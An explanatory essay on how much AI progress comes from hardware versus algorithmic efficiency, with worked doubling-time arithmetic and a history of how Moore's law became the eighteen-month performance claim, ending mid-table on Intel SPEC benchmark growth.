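# Whether AI progress comes from algorithms or hardware, and the claim that performance doubles every eighteen months

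## Doubling times and the parts of AI progress

Most accounts of artificial intelligence's rapid improvement since the early 2010s begin with two causes. Developers train each new generation of systems with far more computation, and researchers keep finding methods that get more out of the same computation. People who forecast AI have often borrowed the well-known saying that computers double in performance every eighteen months, or replaced it with a faster rate. Whether the saying is a sensible guide to AI depends on how much of AI's progress comes from hardware. A slowdown in chip improvement would slow AI badly if most of the progress comes from hardware, but it might matter much less if most comes from better methods.

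### From a doubling time to a yearly rate

A doubling time is the time that a quantity growing at a constant percentage rate takes to double. If it is T months, a year contains 12/T doublings, and the quantity grows each year by the factor

g = 2^(12/T)

Performance that doubles every eighteen months grows about 59% a year, because a year is two-thirds of the doubling time and 2^(2/3) is about 1.59. Spreading the 100% growth evenly over eighteen months would give 67% a year, which is too high because it ignores compounding. If performance grows by a factor of g each year, its doubling time in months is T = 12 × ln 2 / ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm.

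| Doubling time | Growth factor per year | Growth factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41 | 32 |
| 18 months | 1.59 | about 100 |
| 16 months | 1.68 | about 180 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | about 33,000 |
| 3.6 months | 10 | about 11 billion |

Over a decade, performance that doubles every 18 months grows about three times as much as performance that doubles every 24 months. The ten-year figures at the bottom of the table are hard to take seriously as projections. A doubling time of 3.6 months is better read as a description of the few years of data behind it.

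Halving a doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, which is easy to miss when people quote only the months. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR once estimated that time horizons double every 7 months, and later estimated about 3.5 months for newer models. The essay *METR Time Horizons* converts these to yearly growth factors of about 3.3 and about 10.

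Projections also depend on the starting date. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. It projects roughly 3,000 times more by 2030 in one passage and 125 times more in another. Both figures fit the same rate if the first counts five years of growth (5⁵ is 3,125) and the second counts three (5³ is 125).

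### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers using data, which takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, regardless of how well the developer uses them. FLOP per second measures speed rather than amount, though papers often blur the distinction.

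The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its benchmark, with a price of about $30,000 and a speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, a single H100 would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is calculated by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, and averaging over the text. A perfect predictor would score zero.

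Small differences in loss can separate models of very different ability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's own code. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average about as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among 2.7 options, and GPT-4 among 2.5.

Loss does not account for the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Pachocki adds that letting a model reason step by step before it answers greatly raises its ability without changing its loss.

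A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as model size, data and training compute grow. The simplest version uses compute alone:

L(C) = L₀ + a / C^b

Here C is training compute, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. L₀ is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable even in principle. OpenAI does not know the value of L₀ for its data. Because the exponent b is small, AI developers think about compute in multiples of ten. If b were 0.05, ten times more compute would cut the part of the loss above L₀ by about 11%, and halving that part would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times more compute.

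Bengio and colleagues note that the scaling laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but the laws are observed regularities and could fail beyond the range seen so far. They also predict a technical score, and OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as they predicted.

### Effective compute and the accounting identity

A scaling law describes one set of methods, so the curve moves when researchers find better ones. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI draws the curve as a line of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the line to the left, because the same capability now takes less compute, and the size of the shift is the gain in efficiency. One can also measure the gain vertically, as more capability from the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress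 both ways. The horizontal measure is the useful one for accounting, because it is a pure number that can multiply compute.

Algorithmic efficiency in this sense is how little training compute a fixed level of performance requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training job that occupied 10,000 H100s in 2022. If efficiency triples each year, the same job would need only about 1,000 two years later. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading because the measure normally includes gains from better training data, which Ho suspects account for most of the improvement.

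Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute, the amount of computation that the methods of some base year would have needed for the same result:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a company could calculate its efficiency gains. The company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. From the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, it calculates that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3. Training compute tripled, so effective compute, the product of the two gains, rose by a factor of 10.

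Training compute breaks down further:

training compute = price-performance × spending on hardware time × utilisation

Price-performance is the computation per second that an inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. A training run occupies its chips for weeks or months without using them up, so the relevant spending is measured as the value of the hardware multiplied by how long the run uses it. Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic.

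At *GATE*'s price, $600 million buys 20,000 H100s, though the full cost would be higher because large clusters also need networking, cooling and power. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, these chips perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Doubling the number of chips or days would double that total. Raising utilisation could increase it by at most a factor of 2.5, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%.

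*GATE* uses a compact version of the same accounting. If a dollar of hardware provides H operations per year, and each of those is worth S effective operations, then a unit of effective compute costs 1/(H × S) dollars. Doubling either H or S halves that cost. The timing differs, though, because better software raises the output of every chip already installed, while a better chip design helps only those who buy the new chip.

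### Computing shares

Because the identity is a product, growth factors multiply and their logarithms add. Suppose that training compute grows 5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3 times, which are close to commonly quoted estimates. Effective compute then grows 15 times a year, and in logarithms

ln 15 = ln 5 + ln 3, or 2.71 = 1.61 + 1.10

Compute accounts for 1.61 of the 2.71, or about 59% of the growth, and efficiency accounts for the other 41%. The combined doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 2.71, or about three months. Compute alone doubles every 5.2 months, and efficiency alone doubles every 7.6 months.

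Compute's logarithmic share is 59% whether the period is one year, two or ten. The comparison between the raw factors changes with the period. They are 5 and 3 over one year but 25 and 9 over two, which makes compute seem to matter far more.

Compute's share of progress depends on the estimate used for efficiency. Bengio and colleagues give a range of 2 to 6 times a year for efficiency gains, which puts compute's share at 70% at the low end and 47% at the high end. Estimates over a longer period give a similar share. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of more than four orders of magnitude from efficiency over ten years, and seven from compute. Orders of magnitude are already logarithms, so compute's share is 7/(7 + 4), or a little under 64%.

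### What "hardware progress" means

Growth in physical computation accounts for about 59% of the growth in effective compute in the worked example, but only part of that comes from better hardware. If price-performance doubles every 24 months, it grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, and spending and utilisation must supply the remaining factor of 3.5 in the fivefold annual growth in computation. Cheaper computation would then account for 13% of the growth in effective compute, bigger budgets (with any gain in utilisation) for 47%, and better methods for 41%. Even if price-performance doubled every eighteen months, its share would be only 17%. The same numbers are therefore consistent with both the claim that AI progress is mostly hardware and the claim that better chips play a minor part.

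"Hardware progress" can mean faster chips, cheaper computation or larger purchases, which do not move together. Venkat Somala and Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Broadcom TPU compute shipments doubled from Q2 to Q3 2026* that shipments of Google's AI chip, the TPU, from its supplier Broadcom rose by about 65% in units between those quarters, while their total computing power doubled. Computing power per chip must therefore have risen by about 21%. By the logarithmic method, 72% of the growth in computing power came from shipping more chips and 28% from shipping better ones. These figures don't show whether computation became cheaper, because price-performance would be unchanged if each chip also cost 21% more.

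Industry totals also mix the components. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimate that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. That is much faster than doubling every eighteen months, but it measures how much computing power people bought, which can double because buyers order more chips, even if the chips don't improve.

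### A share is not a cause

In the worked example, 59% is training compute's share of the growth in the product of compute and efficiency. If training compute stopped growing, progress would continue at 41% of its pace only with efficiency still improving threefold a year. Whether it would can't be inferred from the identity. Gundlach and colleagues call the two forces "tightly coupled", and some methods save little or no compute in small training runs but a great deal in large ones.

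Davidson's invented company illustrates the difficulty. Suppose it also tries its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, and finds that the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result. New methods alone increase effective compute by a factor of 2.5, and more compute alone increases it by a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give 7.5, but effective compute grew by a factor of 10. The remaining factor of 1.33 appears only when the company has both. Counting the compute first attributes 48% of the growth to compute, while counting the methods first attributes 60% to it. Both orders are valid, and better measurement would not settle which to use.

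*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, an earlier note by Ho, points out that the extra compute 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model may not equal the compute saved when 2024 methods reproduce a 2020 model, though people often treat the two as the same. They are equal only if the curves in Ho's picture are parallel. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, also does not fit the picture well. It cuts the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. The definition of effective compute implies that it should also let a developer go past that level with the same compute, but it does not.

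Compute can also affect the discovery of methods. AI companies spend most of their compute budget on research and development, according to Bengio and colleagues, and much of that work is experiments to find out which ideas help. A freeze on hardware could therefore slow the growth of algorithmic efficiency too, even though the accounts attribute all efficiency gains to methods.

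## Where the eighteen-month figure came from

Most people know the eighteen-month doubling as Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In 1965 Moore forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he forecast a doubling every two years. Neither forecast was about how fast computers would run.

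### The cheapest way to make a component

An integrated circuit, or chip, holds many electronic components on one piece of silicon. In the mid-1960s chips were so expensive that the military was almost the only customer, Moore recalled at an anniversary event transcribed in Microprocessor Report (2005). He wanted to persuade readers that chips would become the cheap way to build electronics, so in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) he looked at how many components a chip should hold to minimize the cost of each one.

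A simple chip costs about the same to make and package whether it holds five components or ten, so adding components at first spreads a fixed cost more thinly. But a larger circuit is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it. The yield, meaning the fraction of chips that work, falls as components are added, and the price of the working chips has to cover the failures. If a chip with n components costs F to make and has yield Y(n), then

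cost per working component = F / (n × Y(n))

The cost per component falls and then rises as n, the number of components on the chip, increases. If the yield were e^(−n/50), for example, the cost per component would be lowest at 50 components. It would be about 2.2 times as high at 10 components and 2.5 times as high at 150.

Better manufacturing raises yields, which moves the bottom of the U to chips with more components and a lower cost per component. Moore put the bottom at about 50 components in 1965. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much. A chip at the bottom of the curve would then cost twice as much to make but hold twenty times as many components.

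According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore got the yearly doubling by drawing a line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964. The line starts at one component in 1959, and sixteen yearly doublings give 65,536, hence his forecast of 65,000 components by 1975. Ilkka Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that Moore's article merges two arguments, one from cost curves and one from the component counts of actual chips. The two give slightly different rates. Moore's cost curves put the cheapest chip at about 10 components in 1962 and 50 in 1965, which is a doubling every fifteen or sixteen months.

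Moore checked that the forecast was physically possible. At the dimensions manufacturers already used, 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch, and he thought raising yields would take only engineering effort. But "I never had any idea it was going to be at all precise," he said of the forecast at the 2005 event.

### Why the rate fell to two years

Ten years later, Moore's *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) split the growth since 1959 into parts, much as the identity for effective compute does.

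| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 27% |
| Finer lines and spacing | 32 | 5.0 | 31% |
| Circuit and device cleverness | about 100 | 6.6 | 42% |
| Total | about 64,000 | 16.0 | 100% |

Moore used "cleverness" to mean designs that wasted less of the chip's surface on isolating components from each other and wiring them together. It had contributed more than either of the other factors, but he thought it was nearly used up, because a new type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device (CCD), already packed its components almost as tightly as possible. He expected cleverness to contribute at most another factor of four.

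The trends toward larger chips and finer lines showed no sign of slowing. On their own, they had produced 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one about every 21 months. Moore suggested that the growth rate would change over the next few years, reaching a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

Moore calculated the contribution of cleverness by dividing the total growth by the two factors he could measure. Tuomi objects that the total was wrong. The newest chip in Moore's data, a CCD memory with 16,384 bits, appears on his graph at roughly 32,000 components, but his calculation uses about 64,000. With 32,000 components, cleverness would account for a factor of 50 instead of 100. The two-year forecast still holds up fairly well because it depends mainly on the measured factors. The objection is a bigger problem for the claim that the 1965 forecast had come true, especially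 as Intel withdrew the CCD product within months.

Tuomi also notes that Moore changed what he was counting. In 1965 he counted the components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. In 1975 he counted those on the most complex chips available, which may cost much more per component.

### House's calculation

The best evidence for where the eighteen-month figure came from is Moore's own recollection, quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*. Moore credited Dave House, a colleague at Intel. He recalled House reasoning that chip complexity was doubling every two years and transistors were also getting faster, so computer performance would double every eighteen months. Moore's 1965 article had already noted that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit of area.

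The simplest way to combine the two trends is to assume that performance equals the number of transistors multiplied by their speed. The growth rates then add, and with doubling times in months the sum is

1/18 = 1/24 + 1/72

For performance to grow by a factor of 1.59 a year while the transistor count grows by a factor of 1.41, speed must grow by the ratio of the two, or about 12% a year. At that rate, speed doubles every six years. Over a decade, 32 times as many transistors running 3.2 times as fast would give about 100 times the performance. Measured in logarithms, the transistor count accounts for three-quarters of that growth.

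The assumption that twice as many transistors do twice as much work is a strong one. Tuomi gives the example of Intel's 300 MHz Celeron processor of 1998, which had 7.5 million transistors. A version released a few months later had 19 million because it included memory on the same chip. This memory reduces the time the processor spends waiting for data, but the assumption would imply that the newer chip had 2.5 times the performance even at the same clock speed.

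House's role is less certain than retellings suggest. Moore's words were "I think it was Dave House", and he gave no date. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* dates the change to around 1975 without giving a source, which seems a little early. The calculation needs the two-year rate, which Moore only forecast in 1975, and House was still marketing memory chips that year. He moved to microprocessors at the beginning of 1976 and took charge of Intel's microprocessor components in 1978, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Dave House* (2004). Someone selling processors had good reason to turn a forecast about components into one about performance, so a date in the late 1970s or later looks more likely, but this is an inference from House's career and no dated document settles it.

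In a 2000 interview that Tuomi quotes, Moore said, "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years." Yet in April 2002, Intel stated on its website that Moore's original paper had predicted a doubling of transistors every eighteen months.

### From transistors to cheap computing

If Moore remembered correctly, House's eighteen months applied to performance from the start. Tuomi finds that by the 1980s people were applying the figure to the number of transistors on a chip, the quantity in Moore's own prediction. They later applied it to another quantity and still called it Moore's law.

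| Version | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 12 months |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 24 months, by about 1980 |
| House, as Moore recalled | Computer performance | 18 months |
| Common from the 1980s | Transistors on a chip | 18 months |
| Common from the early 1990s | Microprocessor power | 18 months |
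| Common later in the 1990s | Computing power at fixed cost | 18 months |

People rarely state the assumptions needed to convert one of these quantities into another. Inferring processor power from a transistor count, for example, requires an assumption about how much work each transistor does per second. Scientific American's 1997 interview *Gordon E. Moore* equates the number of devices on a chip with "the potential power of a computer" in a parenthesis in its introduction.

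A whole computer's performance also depends on memory, storage and software, which improve at their own rates. The Computer History Museum's *2015* reports that the amount of data a hard disk can store per square inch grew about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip. Disk speed improved much more slowly, because the disk has to spin and an arm has to move across it.

The claim that computing power at a fixed cost doubles every eighteen months depends on the market as well as on technology. Manufacturers must achieve the technical gains, and competition must lead them to pass those gains on to buyers. AI forecasters would need this version of the claim, which is about price-performance, to estimate how much computation a given budget will buy.

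Moore's 1965 article implies an eighteen-month figure for cost. Moore forecast that the cost of a component would fall to a tenth in five years, which means halving every 18.1 months. The match with the eighteen-month claim is probably a coincidence. Moore did not state the halving time, he forecast only as far as 1970, and the cost of a component is different from the cost of a computation.

Specialists mixed up the versions too. Tuomi cites the 2001 edition of the semiconductor industry's international planning roadmap, which defined Moore's law as a doubling of components per chip every eighteen months but used a doubling time of three years for its own near-term forecasts of microprocessors. The economist Brad DeLong defined the law in 2001 as a doubling of circuit density every eighteen months at little or no extra cost. Density leaves out growth in chip area, which accounted for more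 than a quarter of the doublings in Moore's 1975 analysis.

Tuomi acknowledges that computing power could have doubled every eighteen months even though Moore was misquoted. Tuomi concludes from the data that it did not, but the inventor Ray Kurzweil disputed that conclusion.

### A forecast that became a target

Moore's law has a reputation for accuracy partly because Moore revised the doubling time from one year to two. If the number of components had kept doubling every year from 65,000 in 1975, the leading chips of 1985 would have held about 67 million. Doubling every two years would have given about 2 million. Moore expected the slowdown to be gradual and forecast "several million". Anyone who says that the law has held since 1965 has to switch from the first rate to the second partway through. Moore announced the new rate before the slowdown was visible, so the revision looked like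 a second good forecast, though it could equally have counted as the end of the first.

Moore also had early knowledge of new chips. The last chip in his 1965 data was still in development, and his 1975 revision relied on a CCD memory that was only just reaching the market. Moore explained in 2005 that traces of radioactivity in the packaging caused errors in CCD memories, which failed as products. Growth in complexity therefore slowed almost immediately, rather than over the next five years, as he had expected. The two-year doubling rate was right, but chips held fewer components than the forecast implied.

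The doubling time also depends on which chips and dates you choose. By 1979 Moore was describing his curve as a limit on what the industry could achieve, and most of the Intel chips he plotted fell between one and three orders of magnitude below it. Tuomi notes that a 16-kilobit memory chip could be placed in 1976, when it became available, or around 1983, when, judging by shipments, it was probably cheapest to make. At a doubling every two years, that seven-year difference amounts to a factor of 11. The Computer History Museum calculates that transistor counts on the largest chips grew 41% a year from 1971 to 2015, almost exactly a doubling every two years. But its series starts with Intel's first microprocessor and ends with an Nvidia graphics chip, a very different kind of product.

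The long run of growth was real, but it may have been steady partly because the industry adopted the forecast as a schedule. The museum describes the law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, a benchmark that companies felt they had to meet to stay ahead of competitors. The Chip Letter explains that a published pace could help chipmakers, their suppliers and their customers prepare for the same date. A company that moved too slowly would not create enough demand to pay for the next round of investment, while one that tried to move too quickly risked technical failure.

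In the early 1980s, American firms tried to use next-generation techniques in their 64-kilobit memory chips and ran into delays. Japanese firms improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Prices fell quickly as production grew, so the American firms had to compete with rivals whose costs were already low.

Tuomi doubts that Moore's law drove the industry and credits unusual economic conditions instead, above all the industry's ability to find uses for almost any improvement it produced. The 2001 roadmap gives this view some support, because planners who repeated the eighteen-month slogan were working from a three-year figure. Companies seem to have coordinated around a shared schedule, but not the one in the popular version of Moore's law.

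A trend that companies work to maintain is harder to extrapolate than it looks. Its past regularity reflects what the industry was willing to pay for as well as what the technology allowed, and growing technical difficulty may raise costs long before it slows the trend. The Chip Letter cites a companion rule, sometimes called Rock's law, that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, which is 19% a year, or a factor of 32 over two decades. Extrapolating the transistor trend therefore assumes that sales will grow enough to pay for the factories. If they don't, the coordination that sustained the trend can slow it, because suppliers who expect a slower schedule will delay the equipment that a faster one would need.

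House's calculation also relied on transistors getting faster, which a target for the number of transistors doesn't guarantee. Until about 2006, engineers could shrink transistors and run them faster without increasing the power used per square millimetre of chip, a relationship known as Dennard scaling. The Chip Letter notes that after this relationship stopped holding, performance grew more slowly even though transistor counts kept rising.

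## Whether computers did double in performance every eighteen months

Moore never said that computers double in performance every eighteen months, but the claim could still be true. To test it, we need a measure of performance that works for machines as different as an adding machine and a personal computer. The economist William Nordhaus built the longest record of performance on such a measure. It contains the best evidence for the claim and some good reasons to doubt it.

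### An index that starts with pencil and paper

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) defined one unit of computer power as the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers by hand in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. Nordhaus gathered prices and performance figures for 253 devices, from the abacus to the personal computers of 2006.

No single test suits them all. Until the Second World War nearly all commercial calculators could only add, so Nordhaus compared them by how long an addition took. For the early electronic computers he used formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory and word length, which is the number of binary digits a machine handles at once. The roboticist Hans Moravec devised one of these:

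power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The numerator is roughly how much information each operation handles. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. That time is about 16 seconds for the person who defines the unit. For modern computers, Nordhaus used benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs that play chess, compress files or simulate car crashes.

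Nordhaus also estimated the cost of using each machine. He assumed interest of 10% a year, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, and added operating costs where they mattered. A $1,000 computer costs $200 a year in capital, or ten cents an hour. Dividing the hourly cost by the number of computations done in an hour gives the cost per computation. Price-performance rises as that cost, adjusted for inflation, falls.

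An index made by joining several tests end to end could drift a long way over a century. As a check, Nordhaus had a colleague time an ordinary personal computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. Moravec's formula gave the computer 470 billion times the power of a person, and the joined index gave it 410 billion times. The two figures are close for such a large range, but the check covers only arithmetic, which is a small part of what people now use computers for.

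### The break in the 1940s, and three versions of the growth rate

Mechanical calculators were perhaps ten times better than a skilled clerk. As late as 1946, a champion abacus user in Tokyo beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan in four contests out of five. Price-performance began to grow very quickly around that time. Nordhaus's statistical test dates the change to 1944, though the neighbouring years fit almost as well.

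Nordhaus's estimate of the growth rate after the break differs between versions of the work. *The Progress of Computing* (2001) gave an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, a doubling every 19 months. A 2002 revision lowered the average to close to 50%, a doubling every 20 to 21 months. The published 2007 article gives 45% a year since 1945.

Nordhaus's 2007 figure of 45% is the highest of the three once converted to an ordinary annual rate. It is a logarithmic rate, meaning the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. That factor is e^0.45, or 1.57, so price-performance grew 57% a year and doubled every 18.5 months. Reading the 45% as an ordinary annual rate would give a doubling time of 22 months.

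So the average over six decades fits the eighteen-month claim almost exactly. The individual decades mostly don't:

| Period | Logarithmic growth per year | Doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 14 months |

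Computer performance doubled about every eighteen months in the first decade of computing, before anyone had made an integrated circuit. It grew much more slowly than that around 1980, when people were starting to repeat the eighteen-month figure, and faster than that in the two decades afterward. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period.

The measured doubling time also depends on the benchmark. For 1992 to 2002, Nordhaus compared the index with WorldBench, a test based on everyday office programs. Price-performance doubled every 13 months on the index and every 16 months on WorldBench. Neither test weights its tasks by how much they matter to users, so it is hard to say which is more accurate.

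A second long series, often called Koomey's law after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, tracks computations per kilowatt-hour. It divides the number of computations a machine can do in an hour at full load by the electricity it uses in that hour. This ratio doubled roughly every year and a half from the mid-1940s to 2009. Koomey later found that growth at peak load had slowed from about 2000, with the ratio doubling about every 2.7 years. The series supports the eighteen-month claim less than it appears to, because it draws on Nordhaus's performance estimates and so can't independently confirm them.

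### Tuomi's case against

Tuomi tested each popular version of the claim and concluded that none held. The evidence is strongest for the number of transistors on a processor. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling every eighteen months would have produced about 1.4 billion more. Between the two chips, the count doubled about every 24.5 months on average, close to Moore's own two-year rate.

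Tuomi also fitted trends to shorter periods and found doubling times of about 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, 33 months after Intel introduced its 80386 chip, and 54 months for the early Pentium families. These fits are less informative because they include every processor Intel sold, even versions designed to be cheap or to save power. They also stop before Intel began to put large amounts of memory on its processors, which made transistor counts jump.

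Tuomi measured processor performance by the number of instructions a chip carries out per second. On Intel's processors, this number grew about tenfold in ten years, doubling every three years. But, as Tuomi points out, one instruction may handle a single binary digit or a great many, so counting instructions can miss much of the improvement. Instruction rates did not double every eighteen months, but useful performance may have.

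Tuomi also argues that transistor counts and clock speeds (the number of steps a processor takes per second) could not have combined to give the eighteen-month figure, because clock speeds rose only slowly in the 1980s. This seems to be a mistake. Tuomi reports that clock speeds grew about fourfold in the first decade of the data. That is a doubling every five years, which is faster than the six-year doubling House's calculation required.

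The last test is how fast computer prices fell after adjusting for quality. By 1990, economists had published many estimates, most of them between 20% and 30% a year. Tuomi converts these to halving times of 45 and 32 months, but with compounding they should be 37 and 23 months. The corrected times are still too long, since halving every eighteen months requires prices to fall 37% a year.

Tuomi and Nordhaus disagree less on this point than they appear to. Nordhaus's logarithmic rate of 37% for 1945 to 1980 means that prices fell 31% a year, halving every 22 or 23 months. That is about the top of Tuomi's range. Both sets of data therefore show slower improvement before 1980 than the popular claim does.

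The estimates diverge from 1980. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of computation halved every 13 months from then on, while the studies of personal computers that Tuomi cites for the 1980s found prices falling by 28% to 30% a year, which means halving about every two years. Most of these studies used hedonic methods, which estimate what buyers pay for each feature of a computer, such as its memory, and use that to work out how the price of an unchanged machine would have moved. Nordhaus objects that official indexes of this kind contain no direct measure of performance. The indexes also track the price of the whole machine, including parts such as the disk drive and the case, which were not getting cheaper at the same rate as the processor. In late 2005, a Dell computer that cost $809 contained a processor that cost $218. But Nordhaus calculates that leaving out the other parts would only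 raise the long-run fall in cost from 45% to 48% a year, so they can't account for most of the gap.

Even in the hedonic estimates, the price decline accelerated. One set that Tuomi cites has quality-adjusted desktop prices falling 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% from 1989 to 1994 and 41% from 1994 to 1999. At the last rate, prices halve every 16 months. Another estimate for the late 1990s is only 17% a year, so the choice of method can change the answer by more than the two sides differ.

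### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in 2003. He argued that the right measure was how much computation a dollar buys, on any kind of device, and that this had grown exponentially for about a century, through mechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. On that view, the details of Intel's product range don't matter.

Kurzweil was right about which quantity matters for a forecast, and Nordhaus's data from 1945 onward support his claim of rapid growth. They do not support a steady exponential over the whole century, because Nordhaus found hardly any improvement in price-performance before the 1940s. The early data were also poor. Nordhaus took some figures for the 2001 draft from Kurzweil and Moravec. He asked how they had worked out the performance of the earliest machines but got no useful answer, and he later collected new figures from historical sources.

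Exponential growth is also a weaker claim than doubling every eighteen months, since growth at any constant percentage rate is exponential. Even if Tuomi is wrong to doubt the rapid growth, he could still be right that eighteen months was the wrong doubling time for most of the measures people applied it to.

### A chart and its caption

In a letter to Physics Today, *More on Moore's Law*, Brenner (2001) looked at a chart of transistors on Intel processors that the magazine had published the year before. The chart's caption described growth by a factor of four every three years, which is a doubling every eighteen months, but the line on the chart doubled about every 26 months. Over the roughly three decades that the chart covered, total growth at the two rates differs by a factor of about 70.

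The caption would have been about right for memory chips. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2017) reports that from the mid-1970s, manufacturers introduced a new generation of memory every three years or so, each storing four times as many bits as the last. Flamm, an economist who studies the chip industry, says the resulting eighteen-month doubling became a revised Moore's law in practice. Transistor counts in processors grew more slowly. Brenner accepts eighteen months for the period from the mid-1970s until some time in the 1980s, but in his own example, Intel's processors went from 29,000 transistors in 1980 to about 1.2 million in 1990, which is a doubling every 22 months.

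### Why speed came free, and why it stopped

For about three decades, Dennard scaling let engineers make transistors faster as well as smaller without overheating the chip. It is named after Robert Dennard, the IBM engineer who also invented the standard type of computer memory. The power a chip uses when its transistors switch is approximately

power = N × C × V² × f

where N is the number of transistors, C is the capacitance of each one (how much charge it takes to switch it, per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed.

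Each new generation of manufacturing made the dimensions of a transistor about 30% smaller. Each transistor took up half the area, so twice as many fitted on the same chip. Its capacitance fell by 30%, and it could switch about 1.4 times as fast. Engineers also lowered the voltage by 30%, which alone halved the power each transistor used, because power depends on the square of the voltage. These effects cancelled out, so the chip used no more power than before.

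| Change per generation, same chip area | Voltage falls 30% | Voltage fixed, faster clock | Voltage fixed, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of transistors | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance of each | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Total power | about × 1 | about × 2 | × 1.4 |

Twice the transistors at 1.4 times the speed gives a potential performance gain of 2.8 times per generation. At that rate, performance could double every 24 months if a generation takes three years, or every 16 months if it takes two. Flamm dates the industry's move from three-year to two-year generations to the mid-1990s, so for a few years chipmakers had both the faster schedule and the automatic gain in speed.

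The voltage could not keep falling because transistors are switches, and at lower voltages they are harder to turn fully off while keeping them fast. By the early 2000s, they were leaking enough current to make further reductions impractical. With the voltage fixed and a faster clock, the heat from the same area doubles each generation, as the third column of the table shows. Even at the same clock speed, it rises by 40%.

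Clock speeds stalled around 2003 and 2004. Flamm notes that until shortly before he wrote in 2017, Intel had never shipped a processor that ran faster than 4 GHz. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Extra cores help only with work that can be divided among them. If a tenth of a task has to run in sequence, eight cores finish it 4.7 times as fast as one core, and no number of cores can finish it more than ten times as fast. Heat also limits how much of a chip can run at once. Flamm cites a projection that by 2018 as much as half of a chip might have to stay switched off at any moment.

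### When the slowdown began

Flamm measured the effect on Intel's desktop processors with the SPEC benchmarks, an industry-standard set of tests that time real programs. Some of the programs work mainly with whole numbers (integer tests) and others with decimals (floating-point tests).

| Period | Integer performance per year | Floating-point performance per year | Doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
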